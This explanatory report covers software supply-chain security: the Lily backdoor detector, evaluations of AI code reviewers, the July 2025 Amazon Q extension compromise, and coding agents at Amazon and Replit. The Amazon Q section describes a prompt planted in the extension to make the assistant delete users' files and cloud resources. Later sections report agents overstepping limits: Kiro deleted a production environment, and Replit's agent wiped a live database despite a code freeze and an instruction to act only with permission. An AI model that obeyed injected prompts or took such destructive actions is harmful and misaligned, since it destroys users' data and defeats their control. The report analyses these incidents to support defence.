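A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any that make it crash. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) notes that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. Some projects also fuzz each new commit for about ten minutes. But even if a fuzzer happened to generate the secret input that opens a backdoor, it would report nothing, because a working backdoor doesn't crash the program.

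In 2021, attackers broke into the server that held PHP's code and got past the project's ordinary safeguards. They added a backdoor that let anyone who knew a secret value run commands through a web request on a machine that used the altered version. The backdoor was removed and then added again. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute all three changes to the attackers, but SLSA counts only two malicious changes, which would fit if an honest maintainer had removed the backdoor. It never reached an official release, but Kokkonis and colleagues say that only manual review and luck stopped it and similar attacks.

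### How Lily works

Lily, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues built, uses a fuzzer but also records what the program does to the rest of the machine.

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program must make a request to the operating system, called a system call. For each input, Lily records which types of system call the program makes. A backdoor that runs commands or deletes files needs system calls, so triggering it typically produces an unusual combination of types.

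When a new version arrives, Lily first runs it on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions and records the resulting combinations of system calls as the new version's typical behaviour. Lily then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, randomly altering old inputs to make new ones and keeping those that reach a part of the program no earlier input had reached. If the system calls from one of these inputs match none of the typical combinations, Lily runs the same input on the old version. It raises an alarm only if the old version does not produce that combination.

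Lily reports behaviour that is both atypical and new. If the shop's new refund program saves a copy of every receipt, that is new but typical, so Lily does not report it. If the program emails a manager when a refund is dated 29 February, as the old version did, that is atypical but not new, so Lily does not report it either. If a strange complaint makes the new version start a program that accepts commands from the internet, Lily reports it because it meets both conditions.

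After an alarm, Lily gives the engineer the input that caused it and the changed lines most likely responsible. Kokkonis and colleagues demonstrate this with vsFTPd, a file-transfer program. In 2011 attackers replaced its official release with one that gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)". That release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed them down to seven.

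Lily looks for new kinds of behavior in software, so it can't replace a rule about amounts. The shop still needs its written maximum of 500 to stop someone from raising the refund limit to 7,500. Lily also can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version or check code that the generated inputs never reach.

### What the trials found

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source projects, including PHP, the database SQLite and the encryption library OpenSSL. They chose 432 harmless commits from the projects' histories and made 13 backdoored ones, one per project. To test whole releases, they took 50 harmless updates between versions that the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu had shipped, and planted a backdoor in a copy of each. Fuzzing is partly random, so they ran Lily on every change 20 times, for ten minutes each.

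| | Single commits | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| False alarms on harmless changes | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| False alarms if Lily reported all atypical behaviour | 1,168 of 8,640 (14%) | 199 of 1,000 (20%) |
| False alarms if Lily reported all new behaviour | 902 of 8,640 (10%) | 581 of 1,000 (58%) |

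The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. Neither condition would be much use alone. New behaviour is an especially poor sign of a backdoor in a release, because releases combine months of legitimate changes.

Lily detected every backdoored change in at least one of its 20 runs. The lowest detection rate for a commit was 65% of runs, in the sound library libsndfile. If runs are independent, at least one of three would detect that backdoor about 96% of the time. For releases, the rate fell to around 40% in three projects. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute this to old versions of the harness, the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the software. A project that hasn't kept its harness up to date is therefore likely to get a lower detection rate than the averages suggest.

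A few changes caused nearly all the false alarms. Seven of the 432 harmless commits accounted for all 17 false alarms on commits, and four of those seven were very large merges in PHP. Two libsndfile releases accounted for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases, because Lily flagged them on every run. Rerunning Lily would not clear changes like these, but an engineer has to examine each one only once.

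The main weakness of the experiment is the small number of backdoors. The 50 backdoored releases contain the same 13 backdoors as the commits, planted in different versions. Only three of the 13 come from real attacks, on PHP and the file-transfer programs vsFTPd and ProFTPD. The other ten are synthetic, and the team that built Lily had also published the collection. Even if the 13 were a random sample of real backdoors, a tool that misses one real backdoor in five would still find all 13 about one time in eighteen.

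Kokkonis and colleagues also slightly overstate their results when they write that Lily "would have prevented" real incidents. A single run detected the PHP backdoor 80% of the time. It detected the ProFTPD backdoor 70% of the time in a commit and 43% of the time in a release, which is how the real attackers delivered it. They don't claim that Lily would have prevented the XZ Utils incident.

In tests of deliberate evasion, the most effective attempt cut Lily's detection rate to about half. A stricter mode restored the rate but produced more false alarms.

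### Two hundred false alarms for one backdoor

Nobody knows what share of commits contain a backdoor. If it is 1 in 100,000, checking 100,000 commits once at Lily's measured rates would produce, on average, about 0.9 true alerts and 200 false ones. Only about 0.45% of the alerts would be real, even with a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of backdoored commits. If 1 commit in 1,000 were backdoored, the same check would produce 90 true alerts and 200 false ones, so 31% of the alerts would be real. Few projects are likely to be attacked that heavily.

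Even so, the check may be worth running. If a company makes 100,000 commits a year, 200 false alarms are about four a week. In the release tests, where updates changed between about 1,600 and 2.1 million lines, Lily's reports averaged no more than 12 lines. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to judge a report, the false alarms take 50 hours a year. In return, the company gets a 90% chance of catching a backdoor that might otherwise expose all its customers' data. The 15 minutes is a guess, because Kokkonis and colleagues measured how long the reports were but not how long people took to judge them.

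A slightly worse check would fail this test. If Lily used only one of its two conditions, the same company would get more than 10,000 false alarms a year. Kokkonis and colleagues also cite an earlier tool that looks for unusual behaviour by contributors instead of examining what the code does. It detected 15 of 19 attacks (79%), but its false alarm rate was 10.75%, which would mean more than 200 false alarms a week at this company.

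The calculation also assumes that engineers keep taking the alerts seriously. Occasionally planting an authorised fake backdoor would show whether they do, and would give them some alerts that aren't false alarms.

### AI reviewers and accidental bugs

An AI code reviewer is a language model that examines a proposed change and comments on it, often with access to the rest of the repository. Researchers mostly test these reviewers on accidental bugs, because software project histories contain thousands of them.

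Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest came to light only later. The researchers did not tell the AI reviewers that the changes contained bugs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, for about three dollars per change. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 47.7% five months earlier, so these figures go out of date quickly.

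Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the humans and the model found 82.1% of the bugs. This figure is partly a result of the design, which credited the humans with exactly half of the bugs. It also excludes bugs that nobody has found yet, so a company should not expect human and AI reviewers to catch 82% of all bugs.

The models did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company. In those repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the gap. The models' training data may also have included the open-source projects, but it can't have included the private code.

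The models opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most failures came after the model had opened the right file. Sometimes a model accepted the author's incorrect description of what the code did. The models spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Lily, by contrast, ignores the author's description and evaluates a change only by what the program does when it runs.

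Other tests in 2026 produced lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 known defects in Python projects. The best found about a third, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that several leading tools identified about 40% of the problems human reviewers raised. The three tests used different models, bugs and scoring rules, so the gap between 8% and 72% is not due only to product quality. For example, most systems in Pereira and colleagues' test used older models and worked from the changed lines, while the models Yang and colleagues tested could explore the whole repository.

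None of these detection rates comes with a false alarm rate for harmless changes. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and a reviewer that comments on nearly everything can't be used as a gate. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what gets merged. Yang and colleagues would let AI work without human review only on narrow changes that could do little damage.

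Vendors tend instead to publish how often engineers accept a reviewer's comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers change their code after 52.7% of the comments from its AI reviewer. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026). Both figures suggest that the comments are worth reading, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewers missed. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but the tool missed more than 90% of the known defects.

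OpenAI accepts some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore or switch off a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit outweighs the time a person spends checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. The expected benefit is the chance that the comment is correct, multiplied by the damage it would prevent. By this rule, an ordinary bug must be fairly likely to be real before it merits a comment. A backdoor in a payment system could do so much damage that even a 2% suspicion may be worth an hour of someone's time. A company might therefore want a separate check for deliberate harm that sends its alerts to the security team.

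### AI reviewers and planted harm

Datadog runs a check of this kind, called BewAIre, which gives a language model each change along with information about the author and repository, and asks whether the change is malicious. It splits very long changes into pieces and raises an alarm if the model finds any piece malicious. According to Lamb and colleagues, the system checks changes that engineers have already merged, so it would detect a malicious merge soon afterwards but not prevent it.

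They tested it on several hundred changes, including real attacks, simulated attacks and harmless work by Datadog's engineers. They report a false alarm rate of 0.03% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that the system clears. If it cleared nearly all the harmless changes, it must have detected at least about 87% of the attacks.

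The false alarm rate of 0.03% is harder to interpret, because it means one false alarm in about 3,300 harmless changes, and a few hundred changes are too few to measure a rate that low. The figure may come from the months in which the security team checked the system's alerts on live code. If it is right, the system produces about three false alarms a week from Datadog's nearly 10,000 weekly changes. An early prototype had a rate above 10%, which would have meant about 1,000 false alarms a week.

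If one change in 100,000 is malicious, a detection rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 0.03% would make nearly 3% of alerts real, about six times the share for Lily. But both rates are a vendor's own figures for a product it now offers to customers, whereas Kokkonis and colleagues have published their tool and data for others to check.

Lamb and colleagues also report that BewAIre detected every malicious commit in its collection of known attacks on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Datadog had months to adjust the model's instructions and the model may have seen descriptions of famous attacks during training. In a later post, Datadog reports that the system has flagged real attacks in daily use, as well as break-in attempts by testers. That is better evidence because the attacks were new, but Datadog doesn't say how many others the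 system missed.

There is much less independent evidence on deliberately planted harmful code. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, put 11 backdoors into a program of about 500 lines. All 11 got past the program's tests and automatic style checks. A small AI model then reviewed the program one function at a time and found six. When Winninger rewrote the program under stricter rules and gave the model a tool for looking up documentation, the model found 10.

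The stricter rules made each part of the program state exactly what it accepts, returns and must never do, so a line that violated one of these requirements was easier to see. This would probably help human reviewers too. But Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and with an earlier set of instructions the model did slightly worse on the stricter version than on the ordinary one. Eleven backdoors are also too few to give a reliable detection rate.

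### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

If an AI model makes a mistake because it misunderstands something, a second copy of the model reviewing the change may misunderstand it in the same way. Such reviews are already common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written changes on GitHub that had received at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the change, though not necessarily with the same underlying model. Three of the four products they compared made more comments per change, on average, when reviewing their own work. This gives no sign of leniency, but the number of comments doesn't show whether the reviewer found the serious problems.

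The clearest evidence of bias comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), in which models rated code more leniently in the conversation where they had written it than in a fresh one. In fresh conversations, they scored a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. In one experiment, instructions hidden in the files led models to write insecure code, which they were up to five times as likely to approve in the same conversation as in a fresh one.

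Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the code appearing in the model's own turns of the conversation, so a company can avoid most of it by starting a new session for the review, which takes almost no effort. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was weak or absent when models judged code that something else had written. They warn that tests with ready-made examples can therefore make a self-reviewing agent look more reliable than it is.

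Another experiment suggests that models can often recognise vulnerabilities in code they wrote themselves. *Broken by Default* (2026) collected 89 pieces of AI-written code with vulnerabilities that a mathematical tool had proved to be real, then asked the model that had written each piece to review its security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. But the experiment included no safe code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

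It is less clear whether a different model does better than a fresh session with the same one. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and added five errors to each. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%). However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The improvement may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

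Song's paper also acknowledges problems with its data. Nobody can check the records of the same-model reviews against the model's original output, and a program determined which errors each review had found, partly by matching Korean keywords. Many of the same-model reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors they found, which would exaggerate the advantage of the mixed pair.

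Yang and colleagues' larger test found no such advantage. Three combined reviews by one OpenAI model found about 61% of the bugs, three by different models found about 60%, and a single review found 57%. People probably wrote most of that code, so the test shows how much combining different reviewers helps, but not whether a model overlooks mistakes in code it wrote.

Osmani, who favours using several different reviewers, cites an engineer who ran four commercial tools on 146 changes. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93% of these were flagged by only one tool. This doesn't show that the tools found different bugs, because four tools that raised random false alarms would also rarely agree.

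OpenAI has a direct interest in whether AI writers and reviewers share blind spots, because the same model writes and reviews code there. Trębacz and colleagues say that no clean direct measurement of shared blind spots exists, so they track indirect signs. In their data, 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes led to an edit, compared with 53% for human-written changes. They describe the reviewer as similarly effective on both. On a set of known problems, however, it consistently found a larger share of those in human-written code. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could a difference in how hard the problems were to find.

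Almost all this evidence concerns accidental errors. When a stranger's text has steered an agent into writing something harmful, using a different model as the reviewer may not be enough, because the second model may read the same text and follow it too. If the text came from a customer's complaint, the company can give the reviewer only the changed code and the engineer's original request. This doesn't work if the text is in the repository, which the reviewer needs to read.

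## An over-powerful pipeline credential: the Amazon Q extension of July 2025

Human and AI reviewers can only stop changes they see. In July 2025 an intruder used a credential from Amazon's build system to put code into the official Amazon Q extension, apparently without any reviewer seeing it first.

### Why pipelines have credentials

A pipeline has to use other systems without a person logging in. The invented shop's pipeline, for example, downloads the refund code, reports test results to the repository and sends the finished program to production. It gets access with tokens, which are long strings of characters that work like passwords.

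A pipeline's token can easily have more power than any engineer. The engineer who raises the refund limit can only propose her change, and a colleague has to approve it. But if whoever set up the pipeline let its token write to the whole repository, anyone who gets hold of the token may be able to add code straight to the main version without approval.

Pipelines often have excess permissions by default. *Granite* (2025), a paper on GitHub's pipeline service, explains that the service sets a token's permissions for a whole job, so every step can use permissions that only one step needs. For example, a spelling check could use the access meant for publishing a release. If the developer specifies no permissions, the token gets the repository's defaults, which can include write access to most things. The paper also describes an attack that altered a component shared by many pipelines so that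 it printed passwords and keys into their logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

Pipelines also run proposed changes to test them before they are accepted. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns in a bulletin on its build service, CodeBuild, that this code can access anything the build environment can (AWS, 2025). If a public project automatically builds every proposed change, a stranger's code may run with access to the project's credentials before anyone has read it.

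### From 13 to 23 July

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from AWS. Programmers can add it to the Visual Studio Code editor by installing an extension whose source code is public on GitHub.

*Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, dates the events from public GitHub logs. The intruder added malicious code to the extension's repository on 13 July. AWS released the code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July, removed it from the repository on 18 July, and released a clean version, 1.85.0, early on 19 July (GMT). Version 1.84.0 was the current release for about 31 hours.

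The public learned of the incident on 23 July from 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, and AWS published a security bulletin that evening. The logs show that the clean version came out more than four days before the article, so Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, was probably wrong to think the company had acted only because a reporter asked questions. AWS says researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a weakness in CodeBuild, and its investigation found that an intruder had already used it.

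The extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That is the total since AWS first offered the extension. AWS has not said how many people received version 1.84.0, and the number may be much smaller.

The inserted text was a prompt instructing the AI assistant to return the computer to a nearly new state by deleting the user's files, and to delete what the user kept in Amazon's cloud. A coding assistant often has the same access as its user, so a working version of the prompt could have destroyed much of what the user was able to delete.

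### A syntax error prevented the damage

The malicious code contained a syntax error. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the error stopped the code from executing. *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the incident's entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, specifies that the code did start when a programmer opened the extension, but the error made its call to the assistant fail.

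The intruder told 404 Media that the error was deliberate, and that the prompt was a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to poor security. Outsiders can't verify this. The customers' files survived because the intruder either made a mistake or held back, not because of any control at AWS.

The intruder and AWS also describe the break-in differently. The intruder claimed to have proposed a change from an ordinary account and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Quinn took this to mean that someone at Amazon had merged a stranger's change. AWS blames an "inappropriately scoped" token in its build service's settings. It says the intruder obtained the token and used it to commit the code.

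These accounts are partly compatible, because a proposed change could have started the build that exposed the token. But if Quinn is right, a reviewer accepted a terrible change, whereas on AWS's account the intruder didn't need a reviewer. AWS's account is more convincing, because the company could see its private logs and was admitting its own error. However, the public evidence is incomplete. Zenity searched the logs for the proposal the intruder claimed to have made in late June and found nothing. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reports that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's activity from GitHub, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which account is right.

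### What the record shows about each control

The token's excessive scope is the clearest failure, because AWS admits it. A build service needs to read the code and receive notice of changes, but it doesn't normally need permission to add code. With narrower permissions, the intruder could have done little more with the token than read code that was already public. AWS says the stolen token was for two repositories, one holding the extension and the other a toolkit for Microsoft's .NET. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, asked whether it also gave access to AWS's other repositories, a question AWS doesn't answer in its bulletins.

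Less is known about how the project reviewed changes. It did have reviewers, since Zenity found that three people reviewed the removal of the malicious code, more than was usual there. AWS called the malicious change "potentially unapproved", but has not said whether the repository required approval or whether the token could bypass such a requirement. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that strong protection of the main version, among other measures, might have made the attack impossible. That depends on whether the protection also applies to automated changes. Projects sometimes exempt their pipelines from review so that a program can update version numbers, and anyone who steals the pipeline's token gets the same exemption.

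Nobody seems to have checked the code between the merge and the release. According to AWS, the release automatically included the malicious commit. The commit had been in the repository for four days, and anyone who compared version 1.84.0 with the previous version could have seen it. Provenance would have accurately shown an official build from the official repository, so a deployment gate could have stopped this release only by requiring evidence that two people had approved each change.

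AWS removed the code from the repository fairly quickly, about 27 hours after releasing it. But AWS credits the discovery to the outside report about CodeBuild and has not mentioned any alarm of its own. It now advises customers to search their repository logs for unusual activity by the build service's credentials. An automatic alert for such activity might have caught the intruder on 13 July, before any customer had the code.

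AWS said that no customer resources were affected. Quinn objected that any trace of deleted files would have been on customers' own computers, where AWS couldn't look. He is right that AWS couldn't confirm this by monitoring, but the syntax error supports the claim, and anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check for the error.

His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. AWS withdrew the bad version without telling anyone, so people who still had it installed didn't know they should remove it. Kevin McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that if the intruder really wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, AWS failed the test. Even on 23 July, the company's advice was inconsistent. A spokesperson described updating as "an added precaution" in a statement printed in Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's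 AI coding assistant*, while the bulletin told customers to stop using 1.84.0.

### What AWS changed

AWS revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. On 18 July it also changed its guidelines for handling contributions to the extension, according to Tom's Hardware. It then strengthened CodeBuild to make it harder for code running in a build to reach the service's credentials. AWS acknowledged the limits of this fix and strongly recommended that customers not automatically build changes from people they don't trust. It also told them to revoke write permissions that a build doesn't need.

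AWS itself had trouble following this advice. In January 2026, it disclosed in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* that four more of its public repositories had a related weakness. Each had a list of trusted people whose changes could start a build, but an error in how AWS had written the lists let outsiders qualify. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the error and showed that they could have changed the code in one repository. The credentials they obtained belonged to an automation account with administrator rights over several AWS repositories, some private, according to ITPro's *An AWS CodeBuild vulnerability could've caused supply chain chaos*.

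This time AWS fixed the lists within 48 hours of the report and replaced credentials. It also audited all its other open-source repositories for the same error and found no sign in its logs that anyone else had exploited it. The audit was the most useful step, because replacing one token does not secure similar tokens elsewhere. When Wiz found the error, an automation account still had administrator rights, although AWS had already told its customers to cut such permissions.

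### Package registries move away from stored tokens

The same kind of theft threatens package registries, the public libraries from which programmers download components. If the invented shop publishes a component on npm, the JavaScript registry that GitHub runs, its pipeline may store a token for uploading new versions. Anyone who steals the token can use it from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it. In September 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their npm packages.

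One remedy is trusted publishing, in which the shop tells the registry which pipeline may publish the component. When the pipeline runs, its hosting service confirms its identity to the registry, which issues a short-lived token that works only for that component. This token replaces the long-lived password that a thief could have stolen.

PyPI, the registry for the Python language, introduced the method in April 2023. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), npm followed in July 2025, and GitHub at first meant to let projects adopt the method at their own pace. After the attacks, GitHub pressed them to switch and restricted stored tokens. It limited the lifetime of tokens that can publish to 90 days, as announced in its *npm security update* (2025). On 9 December it permanently revoked npm's oldest type of token, and developers who log in to publish now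 get a two-hour session, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

PyPI publishes the best adoption figures. Trusted publishing accounted for about 10% of the files uploaded in February 2024 and over 25% by October 2025, according to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025). Most uploads still relied on some other credential. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing. The share of files is a poor guide to the share of projects, because a few projects can publish very often. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of several registries, found that three packages accounted for between 59.8% and 70.9% of the npm releases in each of three samples.

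The published evidence for npm is weaker. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) says the method "now covers a large majority of npm publishers", but this counts publishers whose pipeline service supports the method, whether or not they use it.

Trusted publishing would not have stopped someone in the position of the Amazon intruder, because it ensures that a release comes from the right pipeline, and the malicious version of Amazon Q did. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers released a harmful npm package with valid provenance from trusted publishing. Short-lived tokens have a similar limit, since an attacker inside a running build can steal one and use it before it expires.

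The link between a package and its pipeline can also be insecure. In October 2026, Zorz described packages that still trusted repositories whose owners had given up the name (*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Whoever registered the name next could publish new versions of those packages. GitHub now cancels a link if nobody validates it within 48 hours, according to *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026).

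*Publishing securely on npm*, from the OpenJS Foundation, a non-profit that supports JavaScript projects, favours publishing security-critical components by hand rather than through a pipeline when they have a few trusted maintainers. Publishing by hand means the pipeline needs no publishing credential, but it brings back the risk that a maintainer's computer contains unreviewed edits or has been compromised.

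Since May 2026 npm has offered a compromise called staged publishing. The pipeline uploads a new version to a holding area, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login check, such as a security key. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) notes that this approval is required even when the pipeline used trusted publishing, and that Packagist, a registry for the PHP language, plans something similar. Since September, maintainers can approve a version only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

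GitHub is also restricting the remaining npm tokens that skip the second login check. These tokens can no longer add maintainers or create more tokens. From about January 2027, they will no longer be able to publish a version directly and will have to submit it for a maintainer's approval, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

With such a step, a stolen pipeline token would not have been enough to release version 1.84.0, because someone at AWS would have had to approve it and might have asked what the new code was for. But npm requires only one approval, which can come from the person who wrote the change, so the step protects better against stolen tokens than against a malicious maintainer.

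## Coding agents with too much access: Amazon, Replit and PocketOS

Unlike the intruder in the Amazon Q case, who had to steal a credential, a coding agent may already have one, because it can use the permissions of the engineer who started it and any password or token it finds on her computer. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live systems or data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

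### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions (groups of data centres) in mainland China. The Financial Times made this public in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of the newspaper's report, engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

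Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair a test system that nobody else is using, but it is drastic for a system that customers depend on. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. It also reported that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give a duration or dispute the 13 hours in its reply.

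The cause is labelled differently in the two versions, but both describe a missing limit on access, because one engineer's permissions were enough for an agent to delete a production environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But the agent's choice of repair caused the outage, and an engineer making a repair would probably have tried something smaller first. A company can remove the permission much more reliably than it can change how an agent chooses repairs.

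Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. It did not say whether Kiro asked in this case, or whether the engineer had changed the setting. Even if Kiro did ask, the engineer running it would have answered, so no second person would have been involved.

The Financial Times reported another outage, involving Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem on its own, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Perhaps an internal system failed and Amazon doesn't count that as affecting AWS, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

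After the December outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that AWS hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves an engineer's access to production for an afternoon, an agent using her role can still delete anything the role allows during that time. Reviewing each deletion would protect much more, but would take more of the colleague's time.

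### Amazon's shop in March 2026

A few weeks after that dispute, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, many could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours.

According to internal Amazon documents obtained by Business Insider and reported by NDTV, the first outage caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and the second caused 6.3 million lost orders. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives the same figures. Amazon neither confirmed nor disputed them in its public reply. The lost-order figures are presumably estimates of what people would have bought, and some of those people will have come back later.

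The argument over AI's role in Amazon's incidents began with a briefing document for a meeting on 10 March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone had deleted that phrase from the second, perhaps because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

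Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's account contradicts the press coverage less than it seems to, because Amazon was describing outages from one week and the deleted phrase described a pattern over several months.

NDTV links Amazon Q to the outage on 2 March and attributes the 5 March outage to a production change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If both attributions are right, about 98% of the reported lost orders came from the 5 March outage, which has no reported link to AI. The approval process failed in that outage because an engineer could skip it, much like the review of Grok's prompts at xAI.

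Amazon's account of the AI-related outage also describes a missing limit, because it admits that its systems let one engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. An old wiki page can mislead an engineer with or without AI, but an AI tool that summarises the page may hide how old it is.

### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's technology, responded with temporary rules that he said would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important systems. According to the reports based on internal documents, the rules covered about 335 systems for 90 days. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to record it in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and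 some on AI agents.

The Financial Times had described a different rule, requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this to Fortune. In its public reply, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

The denial and the 90-day rules are compatible if the rules depended on which system an engineer was changing, regardless of the tool used. That would also be the better design, because a company can list its critical systems and have the pipeline enforce extra review for them. It can't tell as reliably whether an engineer took a line from an AI tool, and a rule that slows down only AI-assisted work gives engineers a reason not to mention it.

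The 90 days would have ended in June 2026. There seems to be no public account of whether Amazon then kept the rules, relaxed them or measured their effect. Comparing outages in those 335 systems before, during and after the rules would provide some of the best available evidence on what extra reviewers achieve.

Amazon's later public statements are about how to judge engineers. In a memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers call measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and complexity. But they add that these measures correlate well with the results Amazon cares about. Speed still gets attention at Amazon. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team that took an AI model from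 concept to public release in less than a week.

### Replit: one database for testing and for real use

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress. On the ninth day he reported that the agent had deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and had told the agent not to act without his permission.

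Lemkin's application used the same database for development and for real use, so the agent could destroy the live data with the access it needed for its work, without having to find a credential. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this should never be possible.

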